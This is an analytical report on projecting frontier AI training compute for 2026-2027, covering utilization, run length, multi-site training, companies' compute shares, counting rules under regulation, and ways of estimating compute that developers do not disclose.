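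Reflection avoided much of the waiting by using some GPUs to generate new attempts while others updated the model. The drawback is that the model learns partly from attempts by slightly outdated versions of itself. The company still needed 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating attempts for each GPU updating the model, so only 16 to 20 percent of its roughly 10,500 GPUs were doing the part of the work that resembles pretraining.

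The effect on a projection depends on how much of the run is RL. If the 1 GW site spends half of its 116 days on pretraining at 35 percent utilization and half on RL at 10 percent, the total is about 2.3×10^27 FLOP, compared with 3.5×10^27 if it spent all 116 days on pretraining. The 10 percent is an illustration, because developers rarely publish their utilization for RL.

### How long a run can usefully last

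Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes a run of 100 days, in line with the training runs for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3. A longer run gets more FLOP out of the same chips. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and a company that starts early commits itself to older ones.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out the best compromise. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the speed that the budget can buy grows exponentially at a rate g. A run that starts L years before the deadline then yields a total proportional to:

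L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time available for training, and the second is the penalty for buying chips early. The product is largest when L = 1/g. If chips improve faster, g is higher and the best run is shorter. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so their growth rate adds to that of the chips and also shortens the best run.

In a more recent estimate, Epoch AI assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The exponential rates are the natural logarithms of those numbers, 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40. The best length for a training run is therefore 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which Epoch AI rounds to nine. The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from algorithms, whose efficiency might be growing twofold to sixfold a year.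 At sixfold, the best run would last less than six months.

Nine months is a soft limit, because the curve is quite flat near its peak. By the same formula, when compute is adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, a 12-month run gives only 6 percent less than an 8.6-month run, and a 116-day run gives 23 percent less. A longer run on the same chips always uses more raw FLOP, so a company could set a compute record with a run longer than the optimum.

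Nine months may still be too long. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of this estimate, reasoning that a company can add new chips during a run. But a run mostly keeps the algorithms it started with, so chips added late have to use older algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their article in May 2026. With their older growth rates, it shortened the best run length from 14.6 months to 10.2. Epoch AI's newer rates, with budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, give a little over six months in the same formula.

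Developers also have practical reasons to prefer shorter runs. A bug can force a developer to discard a half-finished run, and a company that rents chips can wait until close to its deadline and then train briefly on many more of them.

Even so, Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. If that trend continues, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The share looks smaller for recent years, since 1.4-fold annual growth in training time accounts for about a fifth of fivefold annual growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

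Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only through more chips, better chips, or fuller use of them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training compute for the largest language models grew 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted exactly one year. It treats one year as the limit on run length and projects that runs will reach it around 2029.

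In an 8.6-month run, the 1 GW site would perform 7×10^27 to 9×10^27 FLOP, more than twice as many as in 116 days. But the run would have to start by mid-April 2027, with the chips already installed and working, to finish by the end of that year.

### Training across several sites

A company can also raise F by linking sites. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch of text. The sites then exchange their gradients, average them and make the same update, so the copies stay identical.

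Data centers that train a model together have to exchange one number per parameter in every step. For a model with a trillion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is 16 terabits. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would need almost half an hour to send that much data, but a whole step should take a few seconds, so companies use dedicated fiber.

Distance adds delay because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of fiber. Patel and colleagues put a round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds, excluding equipment delays. They expected this delay to matter more than bandwidth in the long run, because permits and digging account for most of the cost of a fiber route and extra fibers in the same trench are cheap.

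Google was early to train this way. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centers, with the chips updating the model together at every step. Google did the same for Gemini 2.5, using several groups of 8,960 chips. Epoch AI suspects that the buildings for Gemini 2.5 were close together, perhaps on one campus, so neither training run is proof that the method works over long distances. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected Google to link four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, the farthest about 50 miles from the others, into a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026.

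OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters but apparently went back to one site for GPT-6 Astra. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (Lü Qian, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI pretrained the model at its Stargate data center in Texas.

Microsoft has the most ambitious plans for linking distant data centers. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, according to the same piece.

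Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI among the users of the network but doesn't name any model trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that developers would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet."

In *Multicluster training*, Lockwood quotes another Microsoft executive, Scott Guthrie, who said in 2025 that the network supported up to 400 terabits. If that means 400 terabits per second between two sites, the sites could exchange 16-bit gradients for a 5-trillion-parameter model in about 0.2 seconds.

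Developers can also have chips exchange data less often. In Google's DiLoCo method, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the groups combine their results. Decoupled DiLoCo also doesn't wait for groups that are slow or have failed. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, splitting the cluster into eight groups raised goodput from 58 to 88 percent. The researchers found that models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but their real experiments used only thousands of chips.

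RL is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because a distant site that only generates attempts needs to receive updated parameters and send back text. It can also tolerate some delay.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

To test how widely synchronized training could be spread geographically, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW run across the eastern United States. The design places a data center next to each of 23 gas power plants that have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity apiece, and connects the sites with a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million GB200 GPUs with a peak speed of 2×10^22 FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilization, they would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

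That peak speed is for 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilization, the total would be about 2.5×10^28 FLOP, which is close to what ten of the 1 GW sites would produce in the same time.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run takes 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds. Epoch AI wanted each exchange of gradients to take less than 250 milliseconds, so that the exchanges would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent. The gradients for such a model come to about 1.15 million gigabits. Sending them takes 190 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits per second (15 times Guthrie's 400 terabits), and travel around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, so bandwidth constrains this design much more than distance does.

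Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips and servers. The estimate leaves out the difficulty of getting permits in many states.

The planned batch size is less well supported. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research on smaller runs, and the largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3, a well-documented Chinese model, was 63 million tokens. If the practical maximum were a quarter of the planned size, each step would take about 1.2 seconds and the exchanges could lengthen the run by 18 percent.

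Failures are a bigger problem. Epoch AI based its 30 percent utilization on earlier runs, which used far fewer chips, and assumed that engineers had already solved coordination within each site. In Google's simulation, a fully synchronized run on 2.4 million chips had a goodput of only 40 percent. Dividing the chips into 16 loosely coupled groups raised it to 86 percent, and a real 10 GW run would probably need a similar division.

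Epoch AI presents the design as a test of feasibility and expects training clusters to reach 10 GW only around the end of the decade. It thinks companies will prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power, because a network adds points of failure and some future training methods might need faster connections than long-distance fiber can provide. For 2026 and 2027, the more realistic case is a company that links two or three large sites. Linking two of the 1 GW sites would raise the maximum for a 116-day run to between 6×10^27 and 8×10^27 FLOP, before subtracting the computing speed lost to the link.

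## How much of a company's compute goes to one run

Companies rarely devote all their computing capacity to one training run, because they need most of their chips for other work. This includes answering users' requests (inference), testing ideas at small scale, generating training data, and training smaller models and models they never release. Among the leading companies, the best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024, when its largest final training run used between 6 and 10 percent of the company's compute for the year.

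### OpenAI's spending in 2024

According to press reports based on investor documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. How OpenAI separates training from research isn't public, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute. With inference, the total is $6.8 billion.

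Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Using the middle of each range, about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at $2.12 per hour would cost $390 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, it converted estimates of training compute into dollars. Together, the final runs cost an estimated $500 million, about a tenth of R&D compute. GPT-4.5 alone would be about 6 percent of the full $6.8 billion.

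Some of these inputs are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are projections, and the high estimate of Sora Turbo's training compute is 100 times the low one. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute cost $6 billion and the final runs made up about 8 percent of that.

The share also looks higher in chip-hours than in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to about 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024. If it grew steadily, GPT-4.5's 185 million H100-hours were about 10 percent of the year's total. The shares differ because Epoch AI priced the run at about $2 per H100-hour, while OpenAI's whole bill works out to about $3.60 per H100-hour. Either the bill covered more than chip rental or the fleet was larger than Epoch AI's main estimate. Epoch AI's alternative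 estimate, based on spending, is 506,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024.

GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which during the run was 20 to 50 percent of the roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had in mid-2024. A projection needs to specify whether it means the share of chips used during the run or over the whole year, because for a run that lasts a third of a year, the first is three times the second.

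The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and they publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the cost of their final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than OpenAI, with R&D compute bills of $141 million and $216 million. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the R&D spending still includes the work on Hailuo.

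MiniMax, but not Z.ai, fits the expectation that a company following the leaders would put more of its compute into final runs because it can skip experiments others have already done. Denain and Wu also caution that they measured dollars. The final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher, because experiments usually get less out of each chip than a final run does. This matters less for projections, which apply the run's own utilization to its share of the chips.

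### Company-wide totals

OpenAI's cloud spending rose to $16.3 billion in 2025. About half, or $8 billion, went to R&D, compared with $9 billion in the earlier projection. R&D's share fell from 74 percent the year before, though the amount spent on it rose. If OpenAI's chips were divided in the same proportions as its spending, R&D had roughly 285,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 900,000 a year later. Anthropic spent less in total in 2025 but put a larger share into R&D, with $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, according to Epoch AI.

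Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The estimates cover inference as well as research and training.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
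| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI converted to chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and a separate calculation from cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, Epoch AI widened the margin of error.

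For Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how many of the parent company's chips the AI lab uses. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, but roughly half of its machine learning compute served its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Meta uses a large part of its fleet to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assigns about half of each fleet to the AI lab but acknowledges that this involves a good deal of guesswork. A projection based on every chip Google or Meta owns could therefore be too high by a factor of two, even before any assumptions about training.

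### Runs at 5, 15 and 50 percent

The table below applies three shares to OpenAI's fleet, for a run of 116 days at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers. The 2026 rows assume that the fleet quadruples during the year. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected growth of about that size, based partly on outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 GW by December.

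| OpenAI's fleet (H100-equivalents) | 5 percent | 15 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (1.74 million) | 3×10^26 FLOP | 9×10^26 FLOP | 3×10^27 FLOP |
| Mid-2026 (3.5 million) | 6×10^26 FLOP | 1.8×10^27 FLOP | 6×10^27 FLOP |
| End of 2026 (7 million) | 1.2×10^27 FLOP | 3.6×10^27 FLOP | 1.2×10^28 FLOP |

The share of a company's compute that goes to one run affects a projection more than most other inputs. With the fleet of late 2025, a 5 percent share gives a run smaller than Grok 4's, and a 50 percent share gives a run six times as large as Grok 4's.

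Of the three shares, 15 percent fits the spending data best. If R&D takes half of a company's compute and final runs take a tenth of that, final runs use 5 percent of the year's chip time. A single 116-day run that used all of that time would occupy about 16 percent of the fleet while it lasted. A 50 percent share is at the top of the range for GPT-4.5, when OpenAI's fleet was far smaller. GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were GB200s, they would make up at least about 7 percent of the mid-2026 fleet.

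OpenAI's budget leads to a similar number. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A twentieth of that is $2.5 billion, which at $1.50 to $2 per H100-equivalent-hour buys enough chip time for 1.6×10^27 to 2.1×10^27 FLOP. This estimate assumes the same share for the final run, so it is only a check on the size of the fleet.

### A share of one site or of the whole fleet

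Many projections assume that one run uses all of a single site, which can be a large or small part of the company's compute. The 1 GW site of GB200s, with about a million H100-equivalents, would have been 58 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so using all of it for one four-month run would have been an extreme choice. The same run would be fairly ordinary for a company with 7 million H100-equivalents, since the site would be about 14 percent of its fleet.

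Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s, built in late 2024 for frontier models, shows how much a run's share of compute depends on what it is measured against. A run on all of the cluster's chips would have used 100 percent of the cluster but only about 15 percent of Meta's AI compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Meta's AI lab had 45 percent of that compute, so the run would have used about a third of the lab's share. An analyst who takes a percentage from one kind of projection and applies it to another can easily get a result several times too high or too low.

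Starting from the whole fleet is also a problem because a company's chips aren't interchangeable. A single pretraining run normally uses one kind of chip, but about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was Amazon's Trainium2, and the rest was a mix of Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Anthropic's largest campus, in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 percent of the company's total, and a larger run would have needed a second site. Cloud companies also serve Anthropic's models to their own customers. This used perhaps a tenth of the compute Anthropic paid for in 2025, and Anthropic may not be able to move those chips to training.

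### Demand from users

A single run may get a small share of a company's compute because customers will pay for the chips now. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its compute spending rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third (third-quarter figure from You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to chips it had bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals.

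When chips are that scarce, a training run costs the company both the rent on the chips and the revenue they could have earned. GPU-hour prices rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May. A source told Axios that Anthropic was scheduling training around peak hours to reduce costs (*AI's compute wars*, 2026).

Leasing is the clearest evidence that a training site may later be used for something else. SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had used for Grok, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A forecast that assumed Colossus 1 would train the next Grok would have been wrong even if its chip count was accurate. The lease is weak evidence about the industry's total training compute, though, because Anthropic could use some of the chips for training.

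Newer chips let a company serve the same users with a smaller part of its fleet each year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew almost twice as fast as their 8-bit computing speed, which grew 2.6-fold. Whether that growth frees chips for training depends on how fast usage grows, and Axios reported in April that usage was growing faster than costs were falling.

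### Competition for a better model

A counterargument is that customers leave for better models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this partly to Anthropic's models being weaker than its competitors', and calls GPT-6 Astra impressive. He also lists problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so the slowdown is suggestive evidence at best.

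A large run is easier to justify financially than it was in 2024. Renting a million H100-equivalents for 116 days at $2 an hour costs $5.6 billion. A model that raised Anthropic's revenue 10% above its third-quarter rate for a year would bring in an extra $6.8 billion, before the cost of serving the added demand. The company can also use a strong base model for later rounds of RL and to distill smaller models, which spreads the cost over several products.

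But competition can increase R&D compute without increasing the size of the final run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If AI assistants double the effective amount of research labor, each additional chip for experiments becomes about 46 percent more valuable, and some of that increase remains until the company has also doubled its R&D compute. On this view, a company whose researchers have many more ideas to test should buy more chips for experiments.

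AI assistants also need chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month. At Anthropic, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

RL, by contrast, increases the final run's share. In Epoch AI's 2024 breakdown, the post-training that turned GPT-4o into OpenAI's first reasoning models used at most about 30 percent as much compute as the base model, and possibly only 1 percent. If RL has since come to use as much compute as pretraining, the final run's 10 percent share of R&D compute in 2024 would be too low for 2026.

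## What counts as the largest training run

A final run's share of a company's compute also depends on which work counts as part of the run. This hardly mattered when pretraining used nearly all the compute. Now a company may use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, have a larger model write some of the training data, and release several models built on one base. Two analysts with complete records of the same project could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of ten.

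### Three counting rules

Epoch AI defines a model's training compute in its database as "pretrain + finetune." It adds the two stages without weighting them and leaves out supporting work, such as generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces).

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities," with some exceptions. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

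California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications."

| | Epoch AI's database | European guidelines | SB 53 |
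|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Not counted | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Not counted | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Pretraining of a reused base model | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Unreleased models | Listed if well documented | Notice can be due before training ends | Covered once training starts |

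The runs projected for 2026 and 2027 are at least ten times California's threshold, so these differences won't change whether the laws apply to them, but they do affect which number an analyst should compare with a projection.

Epoch AI and the Commission both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a company that speeds up training by using 8-bit numbers gets a larger total operation count from the same chips in the same time.

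### Reinforcement learning

Generating a token in RL takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six, as in pretraining. If the model trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations in RL.

In a separate estimate for GPT-5, Epoch AI assumed that RL took between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as pretraining, and arrived at a median total of about 5×10^25 FLOP. Suppose that pretraining took 3.5×10^25 FLOP, a figure chosen here to fit that median. The total is then 3.9×10^25 FLOP with RL at 10 percent and 1.05×10^26 with RL at 200 percent. Leaving out generation lowers the first total by 2 percent and the second by 17 percent, to about 8.8×10^25.

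The effect is larger if the developer discards many attempts because the model would learn little from them. If training uses only one attempt in four, generation takes eight operations for every six that learning takes. The same 7×10^25 FLOP of RL then includes 4×10^25 of generation, and the total without generation is 6.5×10^25. Even so, the amount of RL OpenAI did matters more here than whether generation counts.

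The European guidelines' two definitions seem to differ on whether generating RL attempts counts. For models without systemic risk, developers count only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates," which would probably exclude generation. For the largest models, they also count the generation of private synthetic data, including data they discard. The guidelines don't list RL attempts by name, but the attempts fit that description. Epoch AI's rule is also ambiguous, because its researchers can calculate compute either from GPU-hours, which include the time chips spend generating attempts, or from the updates to the model, which may not cover generation.

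Published comparisons can also mix up operations and chip time. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining. For RL, they give 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At the geometric mean of each range, a model trained for equal chip time in both stages would use 44 percent as many operations in RL as in pretraining, or 14 percent with the appendix's range. A company that says it used as much compute for RL as for pretraining could mean either equal chip time or equal operations.

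When comparing a training run with a capacity ceiling, it makes sense to count the compute used to generate attempts. The ceiling covers everything the chips do during the run, and chips that are generating attempts can't do pretraining at the same time.

It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to train reward models, which are separate models that score attempts. Training them can require millions of sample answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which has co-writers from Google DeepMind, notes that OpenAI researchers credited such models, along with a "universal verifier," for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The European Commission nevertheless lets developers leave out this compute.

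### Distillation and synthetic data

A company that distills a large model into a small one uses compute to train the large model (the teacher), generate outputs from it for the small model (the student) to imitate, and train the student.

Suppose the student has 100 billion active parameters, the teacher has a trillion, and each trains on 50 trillion tokens. The teacher also produces an output for every token the student trains on, which takes two operations per parameter.

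| What counts | Calculation | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10^11 × 5×10^13 = 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| Teacher's outputs | 2 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 10^26 | 1.3×10^26 |
| Teacher's training | 6 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 3×10^26 | 4.3×10^26 |

Including the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs makes the student's total 14 times as large. In this case, running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. Epoch AI's rule counts both the teacher's training and its outputs. The European rule leaves out the training of "parent" models but includes the generation of synthetic data, so it counts the teacher's outputs only if they qualify as synthetic data.

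DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Including the teacher's training would multiply DistilBERT's total training compute by about 34.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that regulators should count a teacher model's cost and compute towards the model that learns from it, because otherwise a developer could shift compute into exempt activities and make a very capable model look cheap. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, which had a reported direct cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger DeepSeek model that V3 learned from.

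This omission is probably smaller than the example suggests. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so V3's total already includes R1's pretraining, and adding R1's full total would count that pretraining twice. RL for R1-Zero, a closely related model, took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base. A teacher trained with that much RL would add around 20 percent to V3's total, plus the compute used to run it.

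*Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving discarded versions of a model out of the compute count because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. Casper and colleagues regard this as a loophole, since trying several versions and keeping the best is part of how developers get a good model.

Their case is strong for a regulator who wants to know what it took to create a capability, but weaker for a list of the largest runs. If a teacher model had five students, its compute would be counted in six totals, and the five small models would all seem to have come from enormous runs. For such a list, it is better to count the teacher's training as a separate run.

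Generating synthetic data usually adds less compute to the total than training a teacher model does. Generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI considers a relatively extreme case. The share depends partly on how much data the developer rejects. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the European rule counts the compute used to generate all 100. Failed experiments in generating data don't count if their only benefit is what the researchers learned from them.

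Here, too, measuring chip time can give a different impression from counting operations. *RODS* (2026), a small experiment, used a 32-billion-parameter model to produce training tasks while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on them. Generation and training each took 448 GPU-hours, so the synthetic data doubled the chip time. But generation took fewer operations than training, because the larger model only produced text and was not itself trained.

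### Several models from one base

Companies often release several models from the same pretraining run. Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 10^27 FLOP and then releases three models over a year, each adding 2×10^26 FLOP of RL to the one before. Their totals are 1.2×10^27, 1.4×10^27 and 1.6×10^27 FLOP. Adding these totals would give 4.2×10^27 FLOP, although the company used only 1.6×10^27.

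The European Commission treats all three as one model. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run and to include anything the same company later does to the model. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP doesn't count releases built on the same model separately. Denain and Wu also counted a shared base only once when they added up a company's final runs. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) presents results once with all training compute and once after subtracting the pretraining that the compared models share.

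It is still unclear which number is the record. Each of the three releases could set a new one, even though the company did no new pretraining after the first. The last total may also combine work done on different clusters, with months between stages. If an analyst had estimated that capacity would limit a 100-day run to 1.3×10^27 FLOP, the third release would seem to exceed that limit even if no single stage had.

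The question is different when one company builds on another's model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters developed a model from Qwen3.5-397B, an open Chinese model with 17 billion active parameters. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, so at 30 percent utilization the run used at most about 4.5×10^23 FLOP.

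Assuming the Chinese developer trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, that training took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Thomson Reuters's total is then 3.5×10^24 FLOP with the base model included, about eight times the total without it. Epoch AI and the Commission include the base model's compute. Casper and colleagues would generally exempt it, because Thomson Reuters got the model for free and anyone else could too.

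Under a separate test in European law, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. On the assumptions above, Thomson's final run used about 15 percent as much compute as the original training.

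### Unreleased models

A large model can matter before the public can use it. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth along with the smaller Llama 4 models, which it trained partly by distilling Behemoth. Epoch AI calculated 5.2×10^25 FLOP from Behemoth's parameters and training data but marked the figure as preliminary because the model was still in training. Leaving Behemoth out would not have changed the record for the largest training run, because Grok 3 had already used almost nine times as much compute.

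A larger internal model could be missing from the public record. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* limits the institute's database to models whose existence is reliably documented. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months. The database can include unreleased models, and when a model has several versions, Epoch AI prefers to list the one with the most compute. In November 2026, it had compute figures for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models.

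The largest run in such a database is therefore a minimum for the largest run that any company has completed, and it is unclear how much larger the true record is. Denain and Wu left out models that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai served to customers without a public release, but doubted that this changed their results much. They thought the companies had either released their largest models of 2025 or built the private ones on the same base models. That guess is reasonable for models that companies sell, but less useful for models they use only for research or to train other models.

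Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as one that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold. A company can therefore fall under the law without releasing the model, and even while its record run is still in progress.

In Europe, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before pretraining begins. The notice has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer may never file a notice for a model it doesn't release.

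### Estimating undisclosed compute

When a company doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI has three ways to estimate it. It prefers to multiply parameters by training tokens, because this doesn't require guessing utilization. There is little room for error if the company reports both numbers, but the estimate can still be misleading if training isn't finished, as with Behemoth, or if the company reports the tokens for pretraining but nothing about RL.

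The second method estimates compute from the hardware, as in the estimate for GPT-4. When a company discloses everything except utilization, the estimate is still fairly accurate, because utilization usually falls within a narrow range. If the number of chips and the training time are also guesses, the errors multiply. For GPT-4o, whose hardware OpenAI hasn't disclosed, Epoch AI used an 80 percent range of 10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP in its spending analysis.

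Epoch AI also gives each entry in its database a confidence label, with these 90 percent intervals:

| Label | Margin in either direction | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Main details reported, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Some important details ambiguous |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Chips and training time mostly inferred |

These margins are very wide for comparing record runs. Even a "confident" estimate of 10^27 FLOP could mean anything from 3×10^26 to 3×10^27. But the label describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and amount of training data), so it can overstate the error in compute. For example, if the "speculative" label on GPT-4 described its compute estimate, GPT-4 could have used more compute than Grok 4, which hardly anyone would consider plausible.

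The third method uses benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models with known compute and fits a curve for each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute. To estimate another model's compute, it finds the value that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. It tested the method by removing the known models one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low.

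This method works poorly for the newest models. Better algorithms raise scores without more compute, so a curve fitted to older models gives estimates that are too high. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which score higher partly because they use more compute when answering. Most of the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, and their developers rarely publish parameter or token counts, so estimates for the largest runs rely mainly on information about hardware.

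A company can estimate its training compute much more accurately from its own records. The Commission expects developers' estimates to be within 30 percent, even if they have to make them before the run is complete.

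## Projections by Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and independent analysts

Few analysts have published a direct forecast of the largest training run of 2026 or 2027. Most published numbers are upper limits on capacity, and some cover only part of the calculation, such as the number of chips in a cluster.

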